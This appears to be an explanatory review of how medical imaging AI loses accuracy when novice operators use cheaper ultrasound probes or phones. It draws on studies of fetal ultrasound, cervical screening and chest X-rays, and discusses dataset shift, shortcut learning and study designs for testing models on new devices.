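# How Medical Imaging AI Performs with Novice Operators and Low-Cost Devices, and How to Test It

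## What changes when a novice scans with a cheaper device

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a picture of the body, such as an ultrasound scan or a photograph of the eye, and returns a measurement or a diagnosis. Most of it uses neural networks, programs that developers train by adjusting their internal numbers until the output for thousands of example images matches the known answers. Specialists usually record these images in hospitals on expensive machines, but the need for the software is often greatest elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* (Kumari and Meena, 2026) reports that in many low- and middle-income countries, obstetric ultrasound is concentrated in urban referral centres, and rural clinics often lack working equipment, steady electricity or people who can scan. Developers therefore offer their models to nurses, midwives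 and health workers who have had hours or days of training and use a cheap probe or a phone.

It is hard to generalize about how much accuracy a model loses when a novice scans with a cheaper device. Some models have lost almost no accuracy, but *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) describes today's clinical ultrasound AI as "narrow single-task models that fail when device, operator, or anatomy changes". That description is very broad, and the paper is proposing a replacement for those models. It is still useful to consider device, operator and anatomy separately, because problems with each need different remedies.

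### Who counts as a novice, and what counts as low-cost

Researchers use "novice" loosely. In *Dynamic assessment of deltoid stiffness using shear wave elastography*, the novices were a medical student and a surgical resident who had some previous exposure to ultrasound and received one hour of training. The inexperienced operator in *Reliability and Inter-Device Agreement*, which compared a handheld scanner with a conventional one, had about ten hours of training. The novice in *Reliability of Sternocleidomastoid Muscle Stiffness Assessment Using Shear-Wave Elastography* had a year of experience. In fetal ultrasound, Kumari and Meena describe a scanning protocol from Ethiopia that any health worker could learn within a day. They attribute the Ethiopian scans to minimally trained health workers in their text but to an experienced sonographer in their table of studies, so it is worth checking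 who did the scanning.

A stricter definition avoids most of this trouble. A novice operator is someone with no earlier experience of the imaging method and between a few hours and about two weeks of training. This definition excludes the examiner with a year of practice, and probably the resident.

Low-cost devices are handheld probes, phone cameras and portable imagers that cost a small fraction of what a hospital machine does. For ultrasound, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) puts handheld probes at $700 to $5,000 and hospital machines at $50,000 to $200,000. The probe used in the study cost $1,350. Skilled operators can still get good measurements from a cheap device. The paper cites earlier work in which trained sonographers with handheld probes dated pregnancies to within one or two days of the hospital result.

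### One ultrasound scan, from patient to prediction

Software can estimate the age of a pregnancy from the circumference of the fetal head, measured on one particular slice through the head. The position and angle of the probe on the abdomen determine which slice the operator gets, and a tilted slice can have an outline of the wrong size, even if the software traces it accurately. Probe pressure can also affect measurements. The systematic review *What Ranges of Probe Pressure Are Applied During Ultrasound Examinations?* reports that readings of blood speed in a fetal brain artery rise as the operator presses harder, which can make the risk of fetal anaemia seem higher than it is.

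The novice also sets the depth of the picture and the gain, the amplification of the returning echoes. *Nurses’ Challenges in Performing Ultrasound Hip‐Screening Techniques for Home Visits* describes a novice nurse who, practising on a doll, set the depth to 5 cm when 4 cm would have been enough, got a poor picture and could not work out why. A few nurses held the probe or the tablet the wrong way round, which flipped the picture, and one did not notice that an image was inverted. Experts rarely make such mistakes and discard the resulting images, so hospital training data presumably contain few of them.

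The device enters when the probe sends out sound and records the echoes. Soylu and Oelze (2023), in *Calibrating Data Mismatches in Deep Learning-Based Quantitative Ultrasound Using Setting Transfer Functions*, write the recorded signal as a product:

W(f, x) = Sφ(f, x) · P(f, x)

Here f is the frequency and x is the depth. P contains everything about the tissue, and S contains everything about the machine under its settings φ. The network's input is only the product of P and S, which doesn't directly show which factor has changed.

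Soylu and Oelze measured how much accuracy a network can lose this way. They trained networks to tell apart two blocks of gel containing glass beads of different sizes, then altered one scanner setting at a time. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 85% with a different output power, 84% with a different focus and 52% with a different pulse frequency. They then recorded a third block at the old and new settings. Dividing one recording by the other cancels P and leaves the ratio of the two machine terms. Correcting for that ratio raised accuracy to 96–98%.

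In a follow-up study, *Machine-to-Machine Transfer Function in Deep Learning-Based Quantitative Ultrasound*, Soylu and Oelze (2024) moved the model to another manufacturer's machine. Accuracy was 50% before correction and 99% after. But the second machine ran at 5 MHz and the first at 9 MHz, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the hardware. Both studies also used raw echoes from gel with no anatomy in it, so the task depended entirely on fine texture. The outline of a skull is a coarser cue and should be less affected by a change of machine.

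The machine next turns the echoes into a grey picture, reducing speckle and raising contrast. Huang, Long and colleagues (2019) point out in *MimickNet, Matching Clinical Post-Processing Under Realistic Black-Box Constraints* that manufacturers do this in different ways and generally keep their methods secret. A developer therefore cannot simply undo the processing. Gao and colleagues mention that handheld probes also have weaker processors and fewer sensing elements, which can lower contrast and add noise. Sending the picture over a wireless link or saving it as video may also compress it.

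The midwife then freezes one frame out of many. A specialist picks the one with the clearest skull outline, but a beginner may not. Blind sweeps remove this choice because the operator moves the probe along fixed paths without interpreting the screen. AI guidance software is meant to make the choice easier by giving the operator instructions for moving the probe.

The software also has to fit each frame to the dimensions the network expects, a step nobody in the clinic sees. Gao and colleagues had handheld frames that were taller than they were wide, and networks built for frames 1.5 times as wide as they were tall. Stretching the frames to fit squashed the fetal head by a factor of about 2.3 along one axis, and the average error was 49 mm on heads that averaged 312 mm in circumference. When the researchers preserved the proportions, the same networks had an average error of 16 mm on the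 same images. A study that stretched the frames would have blamed the probe for an error caused by the resizing code.

The effects of operator and device also interact. In *Evaluation of commercially available point-of-care ultrasound for automated optic nerve sheath measurement*, nine adults who had never used ultrasound swept five portable probes across model eyes. The nerve sheath came into view on 52% of passes with one probe and on 83% to 92% with the other four. Since the beginners and model eyes were the same for every probe, a test with only one of the probes would have given a misleading idea of what beginners can do.

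### Photographs of the eye, cervix and skin

Photographs also depend on both the operator and the device. To photograph the back of the eye, the operator lines the camera up with the pupil, focuses, and takes the picture between blinks. The lens, flash, sensor and field of view depend on the device. For the cervix, the operator controls the distance, the angle and whether the view is clear, while colour and glare depend largely on the lamp and the sensor. One cervical model stopped classifying healthy patients as healthy when a phone replaced the original camera.

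In skin imaging, framing alone can cause errors. Photographers tend to put a lesion in the middle of the picture. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline lesions on a widely used public collection of pictures framed this way, then tested it on pictures cropped so the lesion was off centre. Near the edges of the pictures, the network labelled almost everything as healthy skin. The problem went away when they trained it on off-centre crops. A novice using a phone could take similar off-centre pictures even if nothing was wrong with the phone.

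### Separating the kinds of shift

The account so far fits on one line:

X = g(Z, o, d, ε)

The image X depends on the patient's anatomy Z, the operator's actions o, the device and its processing d, and random noise ε. The idea of an image as an imperfect measurement of hidden anatomy comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which uses it to classify the ways new data can differ from training data. Its examples of acquisition differences include the scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol, but it does not treat the operator as a separate factor. *RadEdit* (2023), which builds on this scheme, adds patient positioning and markings on the image. Including how the operator handles the probe extends the scheme only slightly further.

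Y is the label, meaning the diagnosis or measurement that the model should reproduce, and P is a probability distribution. Three changes matter most here.

| Change | What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | How operators and devices make the image, with the same patients and diseases | P(X given Z) | A nurse with a handheld probe replaces a sonographer with a hospital machine |
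| Population shift | Who comes for a scan | P(Z), or P(Y) for the rate of disease | A village screening clinic replaces a referral hospital |
| Annotation shift | How people assign the labels | P(Y given X) | Trainees grade photographs that specialists used to grade |

Castro and colleagues treat a change in the rate of disease as a separate category, "prevalence shift", but it also concerns who gets scanned, so population shift can include it. They also describe a shift where the disease itself looks different in the bodies of patients from different places, which nobody can correct for without strong assumptions.

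Adding the operator and the device to their notation makes acquisition shift more concrete:

P(X given Z) = Σ P(X given Z, o, d) · P(o, d given Z)

The sum runs over all combinations of operator and device. Moving to a new clinic leaves the first factor, the physics, unchanged but alters the second, the mix of operators and devices. If a clinic sends its heavier patients to the specialist, this mix depends on Z, so comparing novice scans with expert scans also means comparing different patients.

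Changes in labelling are easy to overlook. To detect them, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. An outline that a doctor draws on the image would change, but a biopsy result would not, because the laboratory doesn't use the image. So when experts label the novice's own images, a poor image can spoil both the model's input and the reference standard (the measurement or diagnosis that counts as correct), and the two errors may partly hide each other.

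The remedy depends on the type of shift. When experts derive the labels from the images, a model can in principle work on a new population without correction, provided its training data covered the kinds of patients in that population. Annotation shift may require relabelling the data. The usual remedies for acquisition shift are aligning the images, normalising their brightness, or retraining the model.

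In practice, the shifts occur together. *The silent trial* describes a kidney ultrasound model that lost accuracy when its developers tried it on new patients. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, versus 61), more of them had the obstruction in the right kidney, and their images looked different even after identical preparation. Adding age and affected side to the model's inputs helped only a little, which hints that the image differences mattered more. This is weak evidence, because the model may have used those inputs poorly.

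Quality control can also cause an acquisition shift, even when the device stays the same. If researchers discard noisy or low-contrast scans before training, the model will process such images for the first time in the clinic. Discarding them during testing inflates the model's measured performance, so a study should also report the output rate, the share of scanned patients for whom the model returns a result.

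### Measuring the damage

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it calls negative. Both depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the model calls a patient positive. *Self-transfer learning via patches* (2021), a paper on prostate scans, notes that with scores between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.01 flags almost every lesion as serious and a threshold of 0.99 flags almost none. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

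A study of a measurement such as head circumference needs to report both the mean absolute error and the 95% limits of agreement. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. The limits of agreement are the average difference between two methods plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that holds about 95% of the differences if these follow a bell curve. On ten handheld images, the network of Gao and colleagues put the head circumference below the sonographer's figure every time, by 8.1 mm on average with a standard deviation of 3.9 mm. The mean absolute error is therefore 8.1 mm. The limits run from about −15.8 to −0.4 mm and show that much of the error is a steady offset, which a clinic can correct by subtraction, unlike scatter.

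The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of accuracy that researchers define as acceptable before a study begins. The study shows non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the loss, not just the average loss, is below the margin.

AUC can stay the same even when a new device causes a model to miss more disease. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in healthy patients and 2 in diseased patients, and the threshold is 1. Sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and AUC is 0.92. If a new device lowers every score by 0.5, the ranking of patients doesn't change, so AUC stays at 0.92. But diseased patients now average 1.5, so sensitivity falls to 69%, while specificity rises to 93%. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, missed cases rise from about 16 to 31 and false alarms fall from about 143 to 60. Lowering the threshold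 to 0.5 restores the original sensitivity and specificity.

Noise has a different effect. If the new device leaves the averages unchanged but widens both standard deviations to 1.5, AUC falls to 0.83, and sensitivity and specificity both drop to 75%. Changing the threshold cannot restore the lost separation.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) reports the first pattern in breast screening. The researchers set a threshold using images from one maker's scanner, then ran the model on images from three others. AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. On one scanner, the sum of the two minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance, was only 0.295. Realigning the scores to their old distribution, without any new diagnoses, raised it to 0.651.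 The threshold came from British images and that scanner's images came from Hungary, so the women differed too, but the loss looks like a shift in the scores because realignment repaired most of it. A simulated software update that sharpened the images also upset the balance, without any change in hardware.

### Why a network comes to depend on the device

A network can lose accuracy on a new device even when the features it uses are valid signs of disease, because those features may look different on another machine. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared how models performed on images from the scanner manufacturer they had trained on and on images from other manufacturers. AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The researchers suspect that CT fared best because its acquisition is the most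 standardised. They did not test ultrasound, but its loss would probably be closer to MRI's than to CT's, because ultrasound images depend so much on the operator and on undisclosed processing.

A worse problem is that a model can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. If a cancer hospital owns one type of scanner and a community hospital another, the image texture each scanner produces predicts cancer, and it may be easier to learn than the tumour. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00 and a fracture with an AUC of 0.78. On a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on personal traits and on hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC for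 fracture fell to 0.52, close to chance. Shortcuts are a risk that comes from the data and training, but some models avoid them. Another group's hip-fracture model kept its AUC of 0.99 in a similar test, though that test matched patients on fewer variables.

Even if a network's internal features can be used to identify the device, the network may not use that information for its task. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a classifier that identifies which part of the fetus an ultrasound image shows. Its internal features predicted the scanner with an AUC of 0.91, but the directions it used to recognise anatomy had almost nothing in common with those that identified the scanner. When the researchers removed training images until most of those for each body part came from a single scanner, the two sets of directions began to align. Accuracy stayed about the same, so it did not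 reveal this change.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a similar result for blood cells. The scanner could be identified from the features of all 11 networks, but how reliably it could be identified had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much accuracy fell on other datasets. However, identification was almost perfect for every network, which left little variation for detecting a correlation.

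Operators also leave marks on the images. After freezing a frame, a sonographer types a label and places calipers, the small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement, and hospital archives keep the image with these marks on it. Lin and colleagues trained a network on such images to outline fetal organs, then digitally erased the marks from the test images. The overlap between the network's outline of the head and the expert's fell from 77% to 71%. Raw frames submitted by a novice would also lack these marks. Lin and colleagues doubt that adapting such a model to its new setting would solve the problem, because adaptation relies on the network having learned the anatomy. Training on images without the marks worked better. In recordings of frozen frames, the original network's outlines of the head before and after text and calipers were added overlapped by 89%, compared with 98% for the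 retrained network.

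## Running a finished model on images from a new device

The simplest way to find out whether a model still works on a new device is to run it on stored images from that device. Researchers keep the model frozen, meaning they don't retrain it or change its threshold, and compare its accuracy on these images with its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. This is the cheapest test available because it requires labels for the new images but no new patients or clinic time. It is good at exposing large failures but less useful for explaining them, because two collections of images rarely differ only in the device.

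Research on automated visual evaluation, software that classifies photographs of the cervix, illustrates both points. Most low- and middle-income countries screen for cervical cancer by eye. A nurse wets the cervix with dilute acetic acid, waits two or three minutes and looks for patches that have turned white. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Health Organization meta-analysis in which this method had a sensitivity of 66%, with single studies ranging from 22% to 91%. The software is meant to make the nurse's judgement more accurate and consistent.

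### The early results

In results from 2019, a network caught 97.7% of precancers and cancers on photographs from a long-running study in Costa Rica, with a specificity of 84% and an AUC of 0.91. It did better than both clinicians' opinions and the conventional smear test. But as Hu and colleagues point out, a small team of highly trained nurses took the photographs with a cerviscope, a ring-lit, fixed-focus film camera that is no longer sold.

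Desai, Befano and colleagues (2021), in *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening*, warned against reading too much into such numbers, although at least one of them, Sameer Antani, had worked on the Costa Rican model. One of their own classifiers had an AUC of 0.94 on the images they had used to tune it, but 0.86 on images from the same study that they hadn't used to develop it. Test sets can also make a classifier look better than it is by leaving out the hard cases. Obvious precancer is fairly easy to distinguish from the cervixes of women without HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. The scores overlap much more once the test includes inflamed or mildly abnormal cervixes, which experts struggle with too.

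They argued that a network trained on pictures from one camera tends to fit that camera's pixel patterns and to work well only on that camera's pictures. A network also returns an answer for any picture, even one that doesn't show a cervix. Unless a separate check for unfamiliar images runs first, the user gets no warning that a new device has made the network's answers worthless.

### From clinic cameras to a phone

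In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2023) tested a later network on images from a new device, the Samsung Galaxy J8 phone. They had developed the network on 17,013 photographs of 9,462 women, pooled from five studies that used either the cerviscope or digital single-lens reflex cameras. It classifies each picture as normal, indeterminate, or precancer/cancer. The phone images showed 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. The researchers made three runs.

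| Training images | Test images | AUC, normal versus rest | AUC, precancer versus rest | Width of limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Cameras | Phone, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Cameras, plus phone images from five countries | Phone, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The second run is the frozen-model test. Both AUCs fell by more than 0.2, and the network classified no images as normal. A clinic could not use the network to decide who needs follow-up, because it would classify every healthy woman as doubtful or worse.

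The fall in AUC matters as much as the missing class, because it means the model ranked the women less accurately, and new cut-offs could not have fixed that.

For the third run, the researchers trained a network with the same settings on the camera images plus the phone images from every country except Bolivia. On the Bolivian images, the AUC for precancer was nearly back to its original level, but the AUC for normal was 0.70, not much better than the frozen network's 0.65. Extreme errors (calling a normal cervix precancer or the reverse) were also more common, at 9.1% compared with 3.1% on camera images. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as performing well, which seems fair for precancer but too favorable for normal.

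Only 88 of the women were from Bolivia, and 15 of them had precancer. A standard approximation for the error in an AUC, counting one result per woman, gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.93 for the AUC of 0.79, and about 0.59 to 0.81 for the AUC of 0.70. So the improvement for normal images could easily be due to chance.

The cropping step is worth checking in any test like this. Before classification, a separate network, also trained only on the camera images, finds the cervix and crops the picture around it. Bad crops would have reduced the classifier's performance, as the stretched frames did with the fetal head models, and the drop would again have looked like the phone's fault. The researchers printed the crops for 50 randomly chosen phone pictures, so readers can judge this step for themselves.

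### Why repeat photographs still agreed

Ahmed and colleagues also checked repeatability, which is whether the network gives about the same answer for two pictures of the same woman. Desai and colleagues call repeatability the essential first check for such software and compare it to taking a temperature twice. The network passed this check on the phone images even though its classifications of them were useless.

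To measure repeatability, the researchers turned the three class probabilities into one severity score between 0 and 2:

score = 0 · p(normal) + 1 · p(indeterminate) + 2 · p(precancer)

The 95% limits of agreement between the scores of paired pictures were 0.24 wide on camera images and 0.36 wide on phone images, which is narrow on a scale of 2.

This check missed the failure because the phone shifts both scores by the same amount. Suppose a woman's two pictures score t + b + e₁ and t + b + e₂, where t is the score she should get, b is the error the phone introduces, and e₁ and e₂ are the effects of whatever differs between pictures taken moments apart, such as a slight movement of the hand. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂. The phone's error cancels, however large it is, so the two scores can agree closely even when both are wrong.

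A failing model can give more consistent scores than a working one. If a new device pushes every score into the upper half of the scale, two pictures of the same woman can't differ by as much. In this study, the network trained with added phone images recognised precancer better than the frozen one, but its limits of agreement were wider. It would help to compare these limits with the spread of scores between different women.

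The network's design also kept its answers steady. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. In a separate comparison, a plain two-class network had limits of 0.75, compared with 0.41 for a three-class network with dropout. This averaging reduces the scatter between pictures but doesn't remove the error they have in common.

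### Retraining with a small number of women

The researchers next turned the frozen model into an adapted one. They added women photographed with the phone to the training set in small steps and tested every version on the same 230 women. In one series, they added two normal and two indeterminate women for each woman with precancer, the mix they had used in the original training. These are some of the steps:

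| Women added | Of whom with precancer | All errors | Extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 13 | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| 115 | 23 | 39.1% | 7.4% |
| 130 | 26 | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| 205 | 41 | 37.8% | 8.7% |
| 250 | 50 | 39.1% | 11.3% |
| 350 | 70 | 27.8% | 6.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues report that AUC rose as they added women and then levelled off. The error rates improved less steadily. Most of the improvement had come by 115 women, after which the total error rate moved between 34% and 55% and reached its lowest value only at the last step. Extreme errors showed no clear trend. Accuracy on images from the older camera held up throughout, even as the network learned to work on the new device.

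The version highlighted in the abstract, which had 4.0% extreme errors, added 130 women. The abstract's figure of 26 counts only those with precancer. Desai and colleagues put precancer at about 1% of women in the general population, so a programme might have to screen around 2,600 women to photograph 26 cases with its new phone. A clinic that treats women already diagnosed could collect those cases much faster, but its patients would differ from the women the programme screens.

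That is roughly what happened here. All 154 of the Brazilian women had precancer, and they made up 70% of the precancer group in the phone collection. The largest training addition left 230 women for testing, so 149 of them had precancer, and at least 84 of those 149 were Brazilian. The network could therefore have used a shortcut, such as recognizing the Brazilian clinic's lighting. Nobody has shown that it did, but shortcuts can work very well on chest X-rays. In a study by John Zech and colleagues, reported by Physician's Weekly, 34.2% of images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from another. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

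### Was it the phone?

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a new device lowers their network's performance more than a new country does, and that standardising the device should therefore minimise retraining. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Study Tests Performance of AI-Based Cervical Cancer Screening* repeats the comparison between device and country. The device may well have the larger effect, but the three runs are weak evidence for it.

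The phone images also came from different countries, clinics and women than the camera images, and different people took them. Isolating the effect of geography would have required photographs from a new country taken with one of the old cameras. The second and third runs are also hard to compare, because the second covers six countries and the third only Bolivia. The frozen network's result on Bolivia alone would have shown how much the added phone images helped.

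How women entered the study varied widely by country. Those in Bolivia had tested positive for HPV, and those in Brazil had confirmed lesions and were about to have them removed. In Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand, every woman had been included because of a positive visual inspection. Of the 204 women labeled "normal", 115 came from Cameroon and Thailand, so an examiner had already found their cervixes suspicious. A network that rates those cervixes as indeterminate may be responding to the same white patches. This can't explain the whole failure, because El Salvador's group included randomly chosen women without HPV, and the network called none of their images normal either.

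The labels also look inconsistent. At each site, a local clinician and an expert from the National Cancer Institute chose between normal and indeterminate when a biopsy showed less than moderate precancer or there was no biopsy result. Cameroon and Kenya both recruited women with a positive visual inspection, yet 85 of the 100 Cameroonian women were labeled normal, compared with none of the 122 Kenyan women. The women themselves probably didn't differ that much. If the sites used different thresholds for normal, even a flawless network would have scored poorly on the pooled images. The Bolivian labels come from a single site, so a test there avoids some of this problem, regardless of what the network has learned about phones.

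The other evidence for the conclusion is a map of the network's internal features, in which phone pictures form their own cluster and pictures from different countries are mixed together within it. But the work on fetal ultrasound and blood cells suggested that features can reveal the device without affecting the diagnosis, so the map is weak evidence about accuracy.

Hu and colleagues have cleaner evidence that the device affects performance. They enrolled 8,204 women at eight public health facilities in Zambia and changed phone models during the study, while the country, clinics, recruitment rules and reference standard stayed the same. A network trained on pictures from the Samsung Galaxy A21s had an AUC of 0.91 on that phone and 0.79 on the Galaxy J8. A network trained on J8 pictures had an AUC of 0.83 on the A21s. Switching between two phones from the same manufacturer can therefore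 lower AUC by about 0.12.

The two phones were used mostly on different women, and staff may have become more practised over time, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the phones. Comparing pictures from the women photographed with both phones would remove most of this uncertainty. The researchers also discarded out-of-focus A21s pictures by hand, so the 0.91 applies only to readable images. Women with no visible patches were counted as healthy without a biopsy, which probably inflates the sensitivity. This should affect both phones about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

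Together, the two studies are good evidence that changing the device can by itself seriously harm a model's performance. It is still unclear whether changing the device does more harm than changing the country.

### When the ranking holds up better than the threshold

The cervical network lost its ability both to rank images and to classify them, but in several recent studies of chest X-rays, ranking suffered much less than classification. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires* describes one such study, posted in September 2026 by Nazim-E-Alam of the American International University-Bangladesh. He trained a model to detect pneumonia on 5,824 children's X-rays from Guangzhou in China, fixed its threshold, and ran it on 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam. AUC fell substantially, from 0.976 in China to 0.798 in Bangladesh and 0.742 in Vietnam,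 but stayed well above chance. Sensitivity at the fixed threshold fell from 95.1% in China to 6.2% in Bangladesh and zero in Vietnam.

The choice of threshold caused part of the failure. It was the most specific threshold that still caught at least 90% of cases in the Chinese tuning data, which was 0.9999728 on a scale that ends at 1. With a threshold that high, even a slight fall in the scores is enough to stop the model from flagging anyone. A more lenient threshold, also chosen on Chinese data, raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh but only to 15.9% in Vietnam. A better threshold would therefore have reduced the failure but not prevented it, because the scores had shifted so much.

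Nazim-E-Alam then used labels for 163 of the Bangladeshi X-rays to recalibrate the scores, which doesn't change their ranking. Sensitivity on the remaining images rose to 88.3%, but specificity fell to 47.9%. There were only 14.1 false alarms per 100 X-rays because most of the X-rays showed pneumonia (about 73%, the figures imply). In a clinic where 10% of children had pneumonia, the same specificity would produce about 47 false alarms per 100 X-rays.

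Even the remaining AUC may overstate the model's performance. When Nazim-E-Alam showed the model only the background of the Bangladeshi images, its AUC for pneumonia was 0.719, and with only the borders it was 0.667. Some of the model's ranking of the images therefore probably reflects how they were made and which children were included.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports similar results for X-rays of a wider range of chest conditions. One network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs dropped from 42.4% to 0.8% at a second institution, although its AUC was still above 0.82. Thresholds can also be off in the other direction. Another network's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0% at the same institution. On a third collection, average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which the researchers attributed to cleaner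 labels. A frozen model can therefore appear to improve on new images because they were labeled more carefully.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai system at 13 hospitals and found a milder version of the pattern. Average AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.970. Sensitivity at the fixed threshold averaged 82.2%, but was only 66.9% for collapsed lung tissue, based on 118 cases.

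None of these studies isolates the effect of the device, because the patients and often the labels also changed. Even so, a frozen-model test has to report more than AUC. It should apply the threshold clinics will use and count false alarms at the disease prevalence in those clinics.

### Fixing the device or broadening the training data

One way to avoid the harm from changing devices is to keep using the same one. Desai and colleagues recommended dedicated cameras, with models trained on images from those cameras, until someone built a model that works on any device. The PAVE study, which the US National Cancer Institute leads in nine countries, uses only the IRIS, a mobile colposcope (a magnifying camera for examining the cervix). *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study* (de Sanjosé, Perkins and colleagues, 2023) explains that women first collect their own samples for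 an HPV test, and trained staff then photograph the cervix of each woman who tests positive.

PAVE also has a better reference standard than the Zambian study. It plans a tissue diagnosis for every HPV-positive woman, including those with no white patches, so a precancer that nobody can see still counts as a miss if the software doesn't flag it. In this first phase, the software's output does not affect treatment.

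*Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 1,832 HPV-positive participants. HPV type and the software's classification of the photograph each independently predicted severe precancer or cancer. *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (De Sanjosé and the PAVE Consortium, 2026) extended the analysis to 7,535 HPV-positive women out of 50,450 enrolled. The risk of severe precancer or cancer was 1.8% among women with the least dangerous HPV types and a normal photograph. It was 42.6% among women who had HIV, carried the most dangerous HPV type and had a photograph that the software classed as severe.

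Those two groups differ in HPV type and HIV status as well as in their photographs, so the gap in risk between them overstates the software's contribution. The overall risk was already 12.2% in women with HIV and 5.9% in the others. The consortium reports that the photographs added information to the HPV type, but it gives risks for the combined test and no AUC for the photographs alone, so the IRIS results cannot be compared with the phone's AUCs of 0.60 and 0.79.

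It is also unclear whether the researchers retrained the model on IRIS images. The 2026 summary says that they trained and validated an "earlier" algorithm and then tested it on IRIS images as external validation. This suggests that the model was frozen, but it doesn't rule out earlier training on other IRIS images. If the model was frozen, it performed better on a new device than the phone results would have suggested. Otherwise, PAVE is a test of the usual approach of adapting a model to one device and then keeping that device.

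Restricting a model to one device has drawbacks. Hu and colleagues note that phone models have short lives and that a dedicated device with a longer production run could help if it stays affordable. But the cerviscope was also a dedicated device, and it is no longer available. Using the same camera also doesn't remove differences between operators.

The alternative is to train a model on images from many devices so that it can handle a new one. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* describes the largest attempt in ultrasound, a model called SonoBase that it proposes to replace today's narrow ones. Its developers pooled 53 public datasets from 17 countries and kept seven of them out of training. In one of those seven, operators with one hour of training made blind sweeps with handheld probes in Sierra Leone and Tanzania, which is close to the conditions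 of a rural clinic.

SonoBase outlines structures but does not diagnose. A person marks a structure with a click or a box, and the model draws its outline. On the blind sweeps, the overlap between its outlines and the experts' was 74% with a click and 77% with a box, compared with 21% for a general-purpose model with a click. Although a novice captured the images, the clicks and boxes came from the experts' own outlines, so these tests did not measure how well the model works when a novice chooses where to point.

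The benefit is smaller for the circumference of the fetal abdomen, the measurement a midwife would want. Given a box around the abdomen, SonoBase had an average error of 18.9 mm, compared with 14.8 mm for an existing medical model, because SonoBase drew its outlines slightly too far inside the true edge. After a simple linear correction, the error was 13.9 mm for both models and 13.8 mm for a model with no ultrasound training. The box already indicates much of the abdomen's size, which may be why training on so many scanners made no difference here. The training made a large difference when the models were given only a click, with errors before correction of 30.5 mm for SonoBase, 40.3 mm for the medical model and 296 mm for the model without ultrasound training.

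Broad training did not remove the effect of the manufacturer either. On kidney scans, SonoBase's overlap varied by only 1.4 percentage points between manufacturers when given a box, but by 42.7 points when given a click. Local images still helped, and five to ten labelled cases from the new setting gave most of the available gain in overlap. The best of three models trained on the African clinics' own sweeps had an error of 10.8 mm.

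The choice between the two approaches depends partly on who buys the equipment. A health ministry that supplies every clinic can standardise on one camera and repeat the frozen-model test whenever the manufacturer changes the sensor or the software. A developer whose app must run on whatever phone a nurse owns cannot standardise, and needs varied training data, probably along with some images from each new phone. In the Zambian study, Hu and colleagues needed 790 pictures from the A21s to reach an AUC of 0.87 on that phone, or 197 if they also used 1,041 pictures from the older J8.

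## Scanning the same patient with two devices

In the frozen-model tests, a new device nearly always came with new patients, so it was hard to tell which had caused a loss of accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem with a paired design, in which they scan each patient with both devices, ideally on the same day. The drawback is the cost of recruiting patients and scanning them twice.

### What cancels and what remains

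Suppose the true value of a measurement in one patient is t. The model's reading is t + h + e₁ from a handheld device and t + c + e₂ from a hospital machine, where h and c are the errors each device typically introduces, and e₁ and e₂ are random errors. The difference between the readings is (h − c) + (e₁ − e₂). The true value cancels, so differences in who gets scanned can't explain the result. Unlike in the repeatability check on cervical photographs, the device errors don't cancel, because h and c belong to different devices.

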